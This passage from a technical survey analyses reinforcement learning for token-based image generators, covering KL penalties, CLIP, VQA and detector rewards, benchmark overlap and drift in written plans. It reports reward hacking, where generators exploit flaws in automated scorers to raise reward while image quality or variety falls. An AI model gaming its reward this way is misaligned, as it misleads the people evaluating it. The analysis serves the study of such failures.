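Without the KL term, individual images scored best, but recall dropped by 0.14 and FID worsened by 2.37. The penalty avoided more than half of the loss in recall and about four fifths of the damage to FID, but it also removed a third of the gain in Inception Score. Yuan and colleagues call the unpenalised result mode collapse. Precision went up, so the images were still good, but the model drew them from a narrower range. A forward KL should be best at limiting this kind of damage.

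The comparison covers one model and one value of β, with no intermediate checkpoints. An unpenalised run that stopped earlier might have reached the same balance of quality and variety, in which case the penalty would only have slowed training.

Every label-conditioned model lost variety even with the penalty. At 384 × 384 pixels, LlamaGen-B gained the most in Inception Score (157.17 to 195.45) and lost the most recall (0.46 to 0.34). The largest model, with 775 million parameters, gained 6 points in Inception Score and lost 0.06 in recall. Policy entropy also fell with both label and text conditioning. Later work tries to maintain entropy directly.

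Classifier-free guidance, a sampling setting that exaggerates a label's effect on the token probabilities, can produce part of this trade-off between Inception Score and FID without any training. When Yuan and colleagues raised it to 10 on one of their trained models, the Inception Score rose to about 390 and FID worsened to about 18. A higher Inception Score with a worse FID is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning taught the model anything new about images.

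The text-conditioned model improved on more independent tests. Its GenEval score rose from 0.306 to 0.324, with gains for single objects, colours and counting, but not for pairs of objects, positions or matching colours to objects. On DrawBench, a set of varied prompts, it improved on all seven measures, including three that predict human preferences and were not part of the reward. Yuan and colleagues did not measure recall for this model or train it without the KL term.

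Their tests of different reward mixtures show how little a CLIP score can reveal:

| Reward | CLIP score on DrawBench | GenEval overall |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.245 | 0.306 |
| Quality and realism only | 0.272 | 0.225 |
| CLIP, HPSv2 and realism | 0.274 | 0.254 |
| CLIP, HPSv2 and quality | 0.274 | 0.260 |
| All of them | 0.274 | 0.324 |

All four mixtures raised the CLIP score by nearly the same amount, even the one that contained neither CLIP nor HPSv2, but three of them left the model worse on GenEval than before training. The two columns use different prompts, so the results do not directly contradict each other. Still, the CLIP score alone would not have revealed that one model failed far more often to show the right objects in the right numbers. CLIP may give sharper, cleaner pictures higher scores regardless of what they depict.

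*VA-π* (Liao, He and colleagues, 2025) later beat AR-GRPO on AR-GRPO's own measures without using an external scorer. It rewarded the same LlamaGen model for choosing tokens that reconstruct real photographs. The model reached a CLIP score of 0.291 and a GenEval score of 0.339, so AR-GRPO had not come near the highest achievable CLIP score.

Liao and colleagues also tested their reward without regularisation on a larger label-conditioned LlamaGen, without guidance. FID rose from 14.36 to 38.63, and precision and recall both fell sharply. Unlike in the unpenalised AR-GRPO run, the images themselves got worse, probably because the model was trained on tokens from real images, partly corrupted with noise, and never on continuing images it had generated. Adding a penalty for assigning low probability to the real tokens lowered FID to 7.65 and worked better than a KL term.

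The KL term did not stop over-optimisation in AR-GRPO either. With β at 0.1, the total reward rose throughout training, but the model's performance deteriorated in the later phases, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. They therefore report results from early checkpoints, after 100 steps for the label-conditioned models and 300 for the text-conditioned one. They do not say which measures fell first or what the later images looked like.

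## 2025: question-answering models as the reward

In the AR-GRPO tests, models of very different quality received nearly the same CLIP score. CLIP gives an image a single score, while a question-answering reward can check one object at a time. Several research groups trained token-based generators on such rewards in 2025, and their benchmark scores rose sharply. But when Jiang and colleagues asked people to rank images by appearance, those from a model trained only with a question-answering reward came last by a wide margin.

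### One question per object

In Jiang and colleagues' system, T2I-R1, the language model GPT-4o mini lists the objects and attributes in every prompt before training. The reward is the average score on questions about them, such as "a red dog?"

If the prompt is "a red dog and a yellow cat" but the picture shows a yellow dog and a red cat, a CLIP encoder that mostly registers which words occur may score the picture almost as high as a correct one. With a question-answering model, separate questions about the dog's colour and the cat's colour should both get low scores. If only the cat is wrong, the reward falls by about half, so training still reinforces the correct dog.

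The reward depends on the picture only through these answers. The background, the lighting and the number of legs on the dog can change freely as long as the VQA model still answers "Yes", just as the English in the translation game could change freely as long as the receiver still produced the right German. The list contains no questions about objects that the prompt never mentioned.

Training also continues after every answer is right, because GRPO's normalisation magnifies even small differences in score. The image generator then learns whatever slightly raises the VQA model's confidence, which could be drawing a larger or more brightly coloured dog.

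Later systems use different questions. *Janus-Pro-R1* (2025) uses a single question for short prompts, whether the image matches the whole description, and averages the scores from several questions for other prompts. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) first ask whether an object exists. If the answer is "No", they also count every question about that object's attributes as "No", so the image earns no credit for the colour of some other object. *LatentUM* (2026) includes visual quality in the question by instructing the model to answer "Yes" only if the object is clearly visible, complete and free of artefacts.

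### T2I-R1: a text plan and an image trained together

T2I-R1 starts from Janus-Pro-7B, which can produce both text and image tokens. The model first writes a plan for the picture. Janus-Pro can't switch to images by itself, so the software adds a marker that starts image generation. The model then produces 576 image tokens based on the prompt and the plan. The plan can state what the prompt only implies. For example, when the prompt is about the flower grown in the country where Amsterdam is located, the plan specifies a tulip.

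For each prompt, the model produces eight plans with one image each. GRPO scores only the images but applies each image's advantage to the tokens of its plan as well. Jiang and colleagues trained on 6,786 prompts, without any real images, for 1,600 steps with β = 0.01. The final reward averages three scores:

- HPSv2 estimates how much people would like the image.
- An object detector, GroundingDINO, checks whether the requested objects are present and, where the prompt specifies them, their number and position.
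- GIT, a VQA model from before the era of large language models, answers the questions about objects and attributes.

The average score on T2I-CompBench, a benchmark of prompts that combine several objects and attributes, rose from 0.39 to 0.53, though some of the training prompts came from the benchmark's own training set. On WISE, whose prompts require some background knowledge to work out what to draw, the score rose from 0.35 to 0.54, compared with 0.50 for the diffusion model FLUX.1-dev. Jiang and colleagues slightly changed the planning instruction for WISE.

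They also trained versions with other rewards. One was an output reward model (ORM), a vision-language model that answers a single question about the entire prompt. The last column of the table gives the human ranking on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Reward | Colour | Shape | Texture | Spatial | Non-spatial | Complex | Looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.6359 | 0.3528 | 0.4936 | 0.2061 | 0.3085 | 0.3559 | – |
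| HPSv2 | 0.8134 | 0.6048 | 0.7311 | 0.2383 | 0.3012 | 0.3899 | – |
| Detector | 0.7422 | 0.5140 | 0.6494 | 0.3044 | 0.3100 | 0.3872 | – |
| VQA | 0.8171 | 0.6019 | 0.7307 | 0.2969 | 0.3088 | 0.4052 | 0.218 |
| ORM | 0.7819 | 0.5638 | 0.7010 | 0.3301 | 0.3103 | 0.3959 | 1.775 |
| HPSv2 and detector | 0.8210 | 0.6074 | 0.7440 | 0.3189 | 0.3076 | 0.4005 | 1.942 |
| HPSv2, detector and VQA | 0.8130 | 0.5852 | 0.7243 | 0.3378 | 0.3090 | 0.3993 | 2.063 |
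| All four | 0.7599 | 0.5742 | 0.6902 | 0.2796 | 0.3070 | 0.3921 | – |

The VQA reward alone produced the best result on complex prompts, at 0.4052, and was close to the best on colour. It would have been a reasonable choice based on the benchmark scores.

### High scores, poor looks

Jiang and colleagues randomly picked 30 prompts from each T2I-CompBench subtask for the human ranking and generated one image per prompt with each of four trained models. Eight graduate students ranked the four images for each prompt by visual appeal alone. First place earned 3 points, second place 2, third place 1 and last place none.

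An average of 0.218 means that the VQA-trained model's image came last at least 78% of the time, since any higher rank earns at least one point. The other three models had similar averages. If they had been equally good and had always beaten the VQA-trained model, each would have averaged 2 points.

The paper is inconsistent about one of those three. Its results table attributes the score of 1.775 to the model trained on the ORM, but its description of the study attributes it to the one trained on the detector. This matters because the ORM also answers yes/no questions about images. If the table is correct, a question-answering reward can produce attractive pictures, and the problem is GIT or splitting the prompt into objects. If the description is correct, the study has no other question-answering reward to compare with GIT. Either way, a single reward came within 0.3 points of the three-reward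 ensemble, which weakens Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that individual rewards do not give satisfactory quality.

The study shows that images from two models with similar benchmark scores can look very different to people. It can't show that VQA training made the images uglier than before, because it left out the original Janus-Pro.

This happened with a KL penalty in place. Jiang and colleagues report one set of training settings, with β = 0.01, which presumably applies to the VQA run too. At that setting, the VQA-trained model's images were evidently less attractive than those of models trained on other rewards with the same penalty. They didn't vary β, so a stronger penalty might have preserved the images' looks.

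### A benchmark that asks the same questions

The benchmark itself uses a VQA model to grade colour, shape and texture. In *T2I-CompBench++* (2023), an expanded version of the benchmark, the VQA model BLIP receives questions such as "a green bench?" and "a red car?", the same form that T2I-R1's reward uses. The benchmark then multiplies BLIP's probabilities of "yes" instead of averaging them, so one missing object sharply lowers the score. For example, probabilities of 0.60 and 0.10 would give 0.06.

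The other subtasks also overlap with the rewards. An object detector grades spatial relations, and the score for complex prompts averages the scores from the VQA model, the detector and CLIPScore. Training on the VQA reward therefore optimises for much of what the test measures, although the test uses a different VQA model.

This overlap can't explain the whole improvement. The model trained on HPSv2 alone, which involves no question answering, averaged 0.716 on colour, shape and texture. The VQA-trained model averaged 0.717, and the original model 0.494. With either reward, the model evidently learned to put the right attributes on the right objects.

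The benchmark grades non-spatial relations, such as a person holding or watching something, by CLIPScore alone, and no reward changed that score by more than 0.008. CLIPScore may be too coarse to detect improvement here, since most of the generators that Jiang and colleagues compare score between 0.30 and 0.32. The benchmark doesn't measure whether a picture is attractive or free of artefacts, which may be why the poor appearance of the VQA-trained model's images didn't show in its scores.

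### Written plans and variety

Jiang and colleagues also tested how much the plan contributes. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many clearly different pictures a set contains. They generated ten images per prompt, so the score can range from 1 to 10.

| Version | Colour | Texture | WISE, culture | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no plan | 0.6359 | 0.4936 | 0.30 | 6.976 |
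| No plan, image tokens trained | 0.7752 | 0.7451 | 0.35 | 6.255 |
| With plan, only the plan trained | 0.8082 | 0.7219 | 0.49 | 8.177 |
| With plan, both trained | 0.8130 | 0.7243 | 0.56 | 8.203 |

Reinforcement learning without a plan reduced variety by about 10%, in line with the lower recall in AR-GRPO, but with a plan, variety was higher than in the original model. Most of the improvement on WISE's cultural prompts also depended on the plan, though texture was slightly better without one.

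The plan adds variety because the model writes a different one each time. If $s$ is the plan and $t$ the sequence of image tokens, their entropies satisfy

$$H(t) \le H(s) + H(t \mid s)$$

The first term on the right is the variety of the plans, and the second is the variety of images for a given plan. Training could reduce the second term while varied plans keep the total high. A user whose detailed description left little for the plan to decide might then get nearly the same picture every time.

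The comparison also lacks a Vendi score for the original model with a plan but no training, so the rise from 6.976 to 8.203 could come entirely from adding a plan. Training might even have reduced variety from a higher starting point. However, training the image tokens as well as the plan did not lower the score. Jiang and colleagues did generate images with untrained plans, but found them only marginally better than images without a plan, partly because the plans sometimes omitted a requested object.

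### Asking about the whole prompt

The ORM comes from *Can We Generate Images with CoT?* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), published four months before T2I-R1. It uses LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, to check whether the image accurately represents the prompt. The question put to the model contains the full prompt, so it can cover relations between objects. This fits T2I-R1's results, where the ORM was the best single reward for spatial relations and GIT's questions were better for attributes.

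To improve the scorer, Guo and colleagues built 13,000 prompts from the six templates that GenEval uses, excluding prompts in the GenEval test. They generated about 50 images for each prompt with the token-based model Show-o, labelled them "yes" or "no", and fine-tuned LLaVA-OneVision on 288,000 examples.

They first used the ORM only to select images. The generator drew 20 images per prompt, and the ORM picked the one most likely to get a "Yes".

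| Generator | GenEval, one image | Best of 20, original scorer | Best of 20, fine-tuned scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show-o | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| LlamaGen | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Janus-Pro | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

The scorer was fine-tuned on Show-o's images but also worked for LlamaGen and Janus-Pro, which generate images row by row. Show-o instead fills in the whole picture over 18 steps. Guo and colleagues also tried scoring the unfinished pictures, but this raised GenEval only to 0.55, because pictures from early steps were too blurry to judge and those from late steps were too similar to one another.

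Selection puts much less pressure on a scorer than training does. The KL divergence between the best of $N$ samples and the original model is at most

$$\ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

For 20 images, this is about 2.05 nats per image, less than the 5.76 nats from an average divergence of 0.01 nats per token. A flaw that the original model produces once in 10,000 images would appear among 20 candidates only about 0.2% of the time, but training can make it common. Good results from selection are therefore weak evidence that a scorer is safe to train on.

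Guo and colleagues also trained Show-o with direct preference optimization (DPO). Like DiCO in captioning, DPO raises the probability of a preferred output relative to a rejected one, measuring both against a frozen reference model. Training on pairs of "yes" and "no" images raised the GenEval score from 0.53 to 0.62, and a second round with newly generated pairs raised it to 0.65. Using the ORM in training and again for selection brought the score to 0.75.

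### How the choice of reward affects unfamiliar prompts

GenEval's templates had shaped the ORM's training data, so these gains don't show how well the training carries over to other kinds of prompt. Tong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT*, tested this by training Janus-Pro on T2I-CompBench's detailed prompts and evaluating it on GenEval's short ones. They used DPO and GRPO with similar amounts of computation.

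The rewards included two models trained on human preferences (HPS and ImageReward), a vision-language model fine-tuned to grade images (UnifiedReward), and the ORM. A fifth reward used T2I-CompBench's grading tools. The last column of the table shows GenEval scores when the reward model only picked the best of four images.

| Reward | T2I-CompBench, GRPO | T2I-CompBench, DPO | GenEval, GRPO | GenEval, DPO | GenEval, best of 4 |
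|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.56 | 38.56 | 78.04 | 78.04 | – |
| HPS | 50.49 | 53.90 | 79.18 | 77.31 | 82.14 |
| ImageReward | 49.76 | 55.67 | 79.26 | 77.67 | 82.41 |
| UnifiedReward | 48.01 | 53.91 | 80.99 | 80.03 | 84.49 |
| ORM | 53.11 | 55.10 | – | – | – |
| T2I-CompBench's own tools | 50.01 | 57.81 | 79.44 | 78.86 | – |

DPO scored higher than GRPO on the benchmark that supplied the training prompts but lower on the held-out one. DPO was also more sensitive to the choice of reward, with a spread of 2.7 points on GenEval compared with 1.8 for GRPO. With HPS and ImageReward as rewards, DPO slightly lowered the model's GenEval score.

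The last row shows most clearly that a large gain on a test resembling the reward is weak evidence of improvement on other prompts. When the benchmark's own tools served as the reward, DPO gained 19 points on that benchmark but less than 1 on GenEval.

UnifiedReward was the best of the three preference and grading models at picking GenEval images, and training with it also gave the best GenEval scores. Tong and colleagues suggest that a reward model that generalises better may produce a generator that generalises better. The ranking was the same for both algorithms, but it covers only three reward models, and the two below UnifiedReward were nearly tied.

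For all three, picking the best of four images worked better on GenEval than training on the reward. Over-optimisation could contribute to this gap, but selection also has an advantage because it scores the GenEval images themselves, while training used only T2I-CompBench prompts.

Extra training helped only up to a point. Increasing GRPO's group size from 4 to 16 under the HPS reward raised T2I-CompBench from 50.49 to 51.99, while GenEval rose to 80.29 at a group size of 8 and then fell to 78.50. Tong and colleagues also trained in rounds, replacing the reference model with the current policy after each one. By the third extra round, T2I-CompBench had reached 51.45 and GenEval had fallen to 78.21. They attribute such declines to overfitting. The changes are small, but resetting the reference model means that training no longer keeps the policy close to the original model, so the policy can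 drift further with each round.

### Selftok-Zero: detectors, questions and a moving reference

*Selftok* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) used two kinds of reward. For prompts such as "3 clocks and 1 dog", a detector checked the objects, their number and their positions. For less structured prompts, the vision-language models InternVL and mPLUG answered questions about objects, attributes and relations, and the reward was the average score.

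The Selftok generator uses tokens that follow the steps of a diffusion process instead of representing patches in a grid. After reinforcement learning, the model, renamed Selftok-Zero, improved from 74 to 95 on GenEval, and its position score rose from 45 to 98. On DPG-Bench, which uses longer prompts, it improved only from 81.80 to 85.57. The same training raised Janus-Pro from 79 to 85 on GenEval and from 83.48 to 84.49 on DPG-Bench.

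Wang, Yue and colleagues conclude that detectors provide a stronger and more reliable training signal than questions. But each reward resembled the test used to evaluate it, since GenEval grades images with a detector and DPG-Bench grades them with questions. The two tests also differ in difficulty and in room for improvement. The training prompts did not overlap with the test prompts, which rules out memorisation, but the generator may still have learned to satisfy detectors. The reported scores do not show whether the images became less attractive or less varied.

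The KL term in Selftok-Zero's training measures the distance from the policy that generated the current batch, not from the pretrained model. It can limit the size of each step, but many small steps can still take the policy far from where it started. If training uses each batch for only one update, the term has no effect, because the current policy is still the one that generated the samples. The ratio ρ is then 1, so the gradient derived earlier, $(1-\rho)\,\nabla\ln\pi$, is zero. Selftok-Zero's high scores are therefore no evidence that a KL penalty towards the pretrained model is compatible with large gains.

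### Combining rewards as a restraint

Jiang and colleagues argue that each reward covers a different aspect of the image, and that using several acts as regularisation because a picture that exploits one scorer must also satisfy the others. The human ranking partly supports this. Adding HPSv2 and the detector to the VQA reward raised the score for looks from 0.218 to 2.063, with no change to the KL penalty.

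Under GRPO, averaging several rewards protects against a flaw only if another scorer marks it down. Suppose a flaw raises one of three scores by 0.15, and the other two scores are the same for every image in the group. The average rises by only 0.05, but subtracting the group mean removes the two constant scores, and normalisation cancels the factor of one third. The advantage is the same as if the first scorer were the only one. Adding more scorers that overlook the same defect therefore doesn't help. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, found that combining rewards only partly prevented artefacts.

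Rewards with equal weights can also differ in influence. HPSv2 scores, like CLIP cosines, usually lie close together, while VQA scores can range from 0 to 1. In a plain average, a difference of 0.2 in the VQA score outweighs a difference of 0.03 in HPSv2. HPSv2 may have most of its effect in groups where every image already passes the other checks, since normalisation then magnifies the small differences that remain. This would explain how it could improve looks without reducing correctness much.

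Adding the ORM as a fourth reward to T2I-R1's existing three lowered all six benchmark scores. Jiang and colleagues don't explain the drop, but a reward whose values are mostly close to 0 or 1 could dominate the average.

Ban, Xie and colleagues tested a remedy for this problem on diffusion models. They normalised each reward within its group before adding the rewards together. One reward came from a list of yes/no questions, and the other was PickScore, a version of CLIP trained on human preferences. On the model FLUX.1-dev, training on the questions alone raised the share of "Yes" answers by 6.8% but lowered PickScore by 2.5%. Training on PickScore alone lowered the share of "Yes" answers by 1.1%. Training on the normalised combination raised the share of "Yes" answers by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%. These measures are the training rewards, applied to new prompts, so the results show that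 the two goals are compatible but not that people would prefer the images.

*Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context-Visual Tokenizer is Key to Unification* (2026) describes a token-based generator trained on an average of preference, lettering and object-detection scores, with a KL term of 0.01 to prevent over-optimisation.

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trains diffusion models with a reward that also includes questions about things the prompt did not request. These questions apply only when the prompt calls for a literal reading, because an extra figure in a painting of a country road may be a legitimate choice. The researchers also wrote detectors for faults that appeared during training, such as unrequested garbled lettering and photorealism in cartoons, but these cover only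 faults that someone has already noticed. A detected fault cancels any positive preference reward for that image. Avoiding the fault adds no reward, so the model can't raise its reward just by passing the detectors' checks. In blind comparisons by users, the full method raised FLUX.2-dev's rating from about 1,133 to 1,202.

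## 2025–2026: does the text plan collapse?

All of these rewards score the finished image, but when a generator writes a text plan first, the score also trains how it words the plan. This training could cause language collapse in the literal sense.

The published plans read much better than the captions produced by training on CLIP-S. The worst are in *UniGRPO* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), where the model's plans became clipped and partly ungrammatical. Zhang and colleagues struggled with unstable entropy in *ReasonGen-R1*, but its printed plans are mostly fluent, if formulaic. Gu, Georgopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Chain-of-Thought Efficiency for Autoregressive Image Generation*, found T2I-R1's plans wordy and sometimes contradictory. None of these groups reports a measure of grammar or fluency, so the evidence is mainly the examples they chose to print.

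### How a picture's score reaches the words

Let $c$ be the prompt, $s$ the plan and $t$ the image tokens. The average reward for the prompt is

$$J = \sum_s \pi(s \mid c)\, V(s), \qquad V(s) = \sum_t \pi(t \mid c, s)\, r(t)$$

where $V(s)$ is the average score of the pictures that the model draws from plan $s$. The policy gradient is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(t)\,\big(\nabla \ln \pi(s \mid c) + \nabla \ln \pi(t \mid c, s)\big)\big]$$

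The first term in the inner brackets trains the plan and the second trains the image tokens. The same reward multiplies both.

Suppose the model writes eight plans for one prompt and draws a picture from each, and a yes/no scorer accepts two of the pictures. GRPO then gives the two successes an advantage of 1.73 and the six failures −0.58. Every word in the two successful plans becomes more likely, including any repeated adjective or missing article. Over many samples, these updates average out to a preference for plans with a high $V(s)$. Training therefore treats two plans that lead to equally good pictures the same, even if one is a paragraph and the other a string of fragments.

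At the start of training, English is probably the best way to write the plan, because the model learned to draw from English descriptions. But the image tokens also depend directly on the user's prompt, so a vague or mistaken plan may do little harm. The plan does have some influence. When Zhang and colleagues changed soft, warm sunlight to bright sunlight in a plan for a photo of a dog, the lighting in the picture changed to match. They show a handful of such edits but don't report how often they work.

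### ReasonGen-R1: supervised plans, then no KL term

ReasonGen-R1, published in May 2025, starts from Janus-Pro-7B, as T2I-R1 does. Zhang and colleagues first used supervised training on 200,000 images to teach the model to switch from text to images by itself. GPT-4.1 mini wrote a short caption for each image. The smaller GPT-4.1 nano then expanded the caption into a detailed description without access to the image, so that it would include only details that could be invented from the caption. Each training sequence contained the short caption as the prompt, the long description as the plan, the marker that starts an image, and the image tokens.

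Zhang and colleagues then trained the model with reinforcement learning for 300 steps, using eight outputs per prompt. The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B first described each picture, then compared it with the prompt and returned 1 for a perfect match or 0 otherwise. Following DAPO, a variant of GRPO from language-model training, they set the KL coefficient to zero, so the objective no longer penalised departures from the supervised model.

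Entropy then became hard to control. In a run with no entropy term, it rose sharply after about 100 steps and performance fell. A fixed entropy penalty of −0.002 pushes entropy down however low it already is. In a run with this penalty, entropy declined steadily and was dangerously low by step 80, and the reward dropped sharply.

The remedy was a coefficient that adjusts itself. Zhang and colleagues add $\alpha \ln \pi(o_t)$ to the objective for each sampled token $o_t$. The average of this term is $-\alpha H$, where $H$ is the policy entropy, so a positive α favours low entropy and a negative α favours high entropy. Training also updates α, by gradient descent on

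$$L_\alpha = \alpha\,(H_{\text{target}} - H)$$

This raises α when entropy is above the target and lowers it when entropy is below. The method comes from robotics, where the coefficient is always positive and can only encourage exploration. Zhang and colleagues instead made α the arcsine of a learned number, which can have either sign, so the same term can correct an explosion or a collapse. (Taken literally, the added term would do almost nothing, because the gradient of $\ln \pi$ averages to zero over the policy's own samples. The training code presumably differentiates the entropy of the whole distribution.)

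Text and image tokens have separate entropy targets, 2.0 and 7.0, which are the averages Zhang and colleagues measured after supervised training. If the unit is nats, 7.0 corresponds to an even choice among about 1,100 codebook entries and 2.0 to one among about seven word pieces. The targets therefore tie the model loosely to its supervised version, but only in how uncertain it is, not in which words it prefers. Ziegler and colleagues' GPT-2, trained with an entropy bonus and no reference model, wrote varied gibberish, so if ReasonGen-R1's plans stayed readable, the entropy target can't be the whole reason.

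The next table gives GenEval scores for the full system and for versions with one part removed or changed.

| Version | Single object | Counting | Position | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Janus-Pro-7B, no plan | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Supervised plans, no reinforcement learning | 0.86 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Reinforcement learning, no supervised plans | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
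| Both, without adaptive entropy | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Both, with a 3B reward model | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Full system | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Learning to write plans made the generator much worse at first, and only the full system ended up better than the original model without a plan. The score of 0.72 probably understates the harm from unstable entropy, because Zhang and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest validation reward from each run, and that checkpoint may date from before the entropy exploded.

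When a 3-billion-parameter reward model was used instead of a 7-billion-parameter one, reinforcement learning lowered the overall score from 0.57 to 0.45, and half of the single-object pictures failed. Zhang and colleagues blame poor reward signals. The scores alone can't show whether the plans, the pictures, or both got worse.

The same problem affects the entropy results. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether the text or the image tokens became unstable first. An image contributes 576 tokens and a plan only about a hundred, so the explosion could have happened almost entirely in the image tokens.

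### Stock phrases and missing apples

Zhang and colleagues counted the words in 1,000 plans. "Sense", "scene" and "natural" each appeared more than 1.4 times per plan on average, "soft", "highlights", "mood" and "sleek" more than once, and "highlighting" and "emphasizing" at least 0.7 times. They interpret these words as signs that the model plans the composition and directs attention to the main subject. The words look more like stock phrasing, since the plans describe the same soft, natural lighting for spoons, refrigerators, cows and pizza.

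These counts don't measure grammar, because shuffling the words of every plan would leave them unchanged. They also don't show that reinforcement learning caused the repetition, because there is no matching count for plans from before that training. Some of the vocabulary clearly came from the supervised data, since the instructions to GPT-4.1 nano asked for the background and mood of every scene.

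The printed plans are better evidence about grammar. Most are fluent, with occasional minor slips such as "A elegant and sophisticated scene", "balance and balance" and a contrast "between elegance and elegance". Nothing in them resembles the strings of "motion" and "stance" that ended the CLIP-S captions.

The plans' meaning suffered more than their grammar. Of the 15 plans printed for counting prompts, three describe a single object where the prompt asks for two apples, two donuts or two beds. The plan for four zebras describes a row of horses in black-and-white stripes. For a painting of an elderly raccoon with a top hat and a red apple, the plan describes "a wise and graceful figure with ornate attire" and mentions no raccoon, hat or apple. A plan for graffiti of the word "WOMBAT" leaves out the word. The model also has the prompt, so it can still draw the right thing, and a plan like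 this earns full reward whenever it does. The full system scored 0.62 on counting, only slightly above the original model's 0.59, so these plans may help little with numbers.

ReasonGen-R1's plans resemble the fluent but vague English that Lee and colleagues' sender produced after training with a likelihood term. ReasonGen-R1 had no such term during reinforcement learning, so its vagueness may come from the descriptions used in supervised training. Comparing its plans for the same prompts before and after reinforcement learning would show whether the vagueness was already there.

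### ShortCoTI: plans that say too much

Jiang and colleagues trained T2I-R1 with a KL penalty and without supervised plans. Its plans are grammatical too, but Gu and colleagues found unnecessary detail in many of them and called this "visual overthinking". When the prompt asks for a circular rug and a triangular coffee table, the plan adds a carpet and gives the table rounded edges, and the table in the picture has the wrong shape. When the prompt asks for six vases, the plan describes five of them at length, and the picture shows seven.

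The instruction for generating these plans asks for 50 words or fewer. The prompt and plan together averaged 93 words, and most prompts are short, so the typical plan was well over the limit. Gu and colleagues don't report plan lengths from before reinforcement learning, so the training may not have caused the excess length.

Their method, ShortCoTI, continues T2I-R1's training with a length penalty in the reward:

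$$-\alpha\,(R - 1)\,L$$

Here $L$ is the length of the plan, α is 0.0005, and $R$ is the sum of T2I-R1's three reward scores, which usually lies between 1.06 and 2.12. The penalty is larger when the picture scores well, on the assumption that an easy prompt needs less planning. If $R$ is 2, cutting a plan from 90 words to 40 raises the reward by 0.025. If $R$ is 1.1, the same cut raises it by only 0.0025, so the model loses little reward by keeping a long plan for a difficult prompt.

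Gu and colleagues also tried a penalty for exceeding a fixed target length and a cruder method that cuts every plan off at 35 tokens during training, even mid-sentence. As a baseline, they trained T2I-R1 for the same additional time without any of these changes.

| Version | GenEval | T2I-CompBench |
|---|---|---|
| T2I-R1 | 78.52 | 52.61 |
| Plans cut off at 35 tokens | 79.65 | 52.79 |
| Fixed target length | 79.87 | 52.86 |
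| ShortCoTI | 80.69 | 53.37 |

ShortCoTI shortened the prompt and plan together by 54.9%, to 42 words, and the plan alone by a larger percentage. The predicted attractiveness of the images hardly changed. The largest gains were in placing objects, where the GenEval score rose from 75 to 84. The numeracy score on T2I-CompBench fell from 62.4 to 60.6.

The second row is the most relevant to language collapse. A generator whose plans stopped mid-sentence did at least as well as one with complete plans. The reward evidently doesn't require whole sentences, so if plans stay grammatical, something other than the reward is keeping them that way. In T2I-R1 and ShortCoTI, that could be the KL term, or training may have been too short for the text to change much.

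Shorter plans weren't always more sensible. ShortCoTI's plan for the rug and the table gives the rug "a rich wooden texture" and places the table on the rug's polished surface. The resulting picture still scored 96.94 on the benchmark, compared with 72.62 for T2I-R1's picture.

### UniGRPO and AlphaGRPO: no penalty on the text

Liu and colleagues trained Bagel, a model that writes text one token at a time but generates images by flow matching, a relative of diffusion. Their results are therefore evidence about text plans, not image tokens. The reward model, fine-tuned on user preferences, scored how well the picture matched the prompt. Liu and colleagues penalised changes to the image half of the model but set the KL weight on the text to zero.

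They print plans for the same four prompts from three stages: the original Bagel, the model after supervised training, and the model after reinforcement learning. The ReasonGen-R1 examples lack this comparison. The original Bagel wrote smooth, elaborate descriptions of workshops and sunlit grassland. After reinforcement learning, the plans are shorter and more like notes. One has a boy gripping wood "while the girl writing on it with a pen". Another contains the instruction "ensure all accurately portrayed per prompt", and sentences begin with a lower-case "render".

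All four plans also include a new stock remark that nothing needs changing, in wording such as "no alterations are necessary", although the task is to draw a picture from scratch. The original Bagel's plans for these prompts contain no such remark. Perhaps it spread because it happened to occur in plans that led to good pictures, and nothing in the reward discouraged it.

Liu and colleagues describe the new plans as purposeful and more closely tied to the picture, and the benchmark scores support that description. Before reinforcement learning, writing a plan lowered Bagel's counting score on GenEval from 0.83 to 0.63. Training only the text half raised it to 0.87, and training both halves raised it to 0.91. The new plan for six cups may be more useful to a drawing model, even if it is worse English. It specifies "exactly six identical cups" in two rows of three and drops the original plan's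 remarks about a calm, balanced atmosphere.

This is the clearest sign of language drift in a text plan, but it is far from collapse, because any reader can follow these plans. Four prompts are also a small sample. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a reward on the final picture can reinforce flawed reasoning, and propose scoring the text directly in future work.

In *AlphaGRPO*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) also trained Bagel, with the KL coefficients for both text and images set to zero. Their reward is based on yes/no questions about content and visual quality, derived from each prompt. In one version, the model writes a plan and draws from it. In the other, it diagnoses faults in a picture it has already made, then tries to draw a better one. The reward depends only on the final picture, so a diagnosis that invents a fault gets as much reward as an accurate one if the new picture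 is equally good. A safeguard gives the lowest reward in the group to any attempt that fails to improve on the first picture, but it doesn't check whether the diagnosis was true.

Huang and colleagues evaluated the images but not the text plans. Training on plans raised the GenEval score from 84.0 to 85.0 at the lower of two resolutions. This version scored slightly below the original Bagel on WISE, where a plan should help most because the prompts require background knowledge.

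No one has trained the same generator with and without a KL term on the text and compared the plans. ReasonGen-R1 shows that plans can stay mostly fluent through 300 steps without the KL term, but UniGRPO shows that they can also start to become ungrammatical.

### The same question in language models

Reasoning models that produce only text have a similar gap in their training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable reward (RLVR), the model writes out its reasoning and then an answer, and the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define drift as

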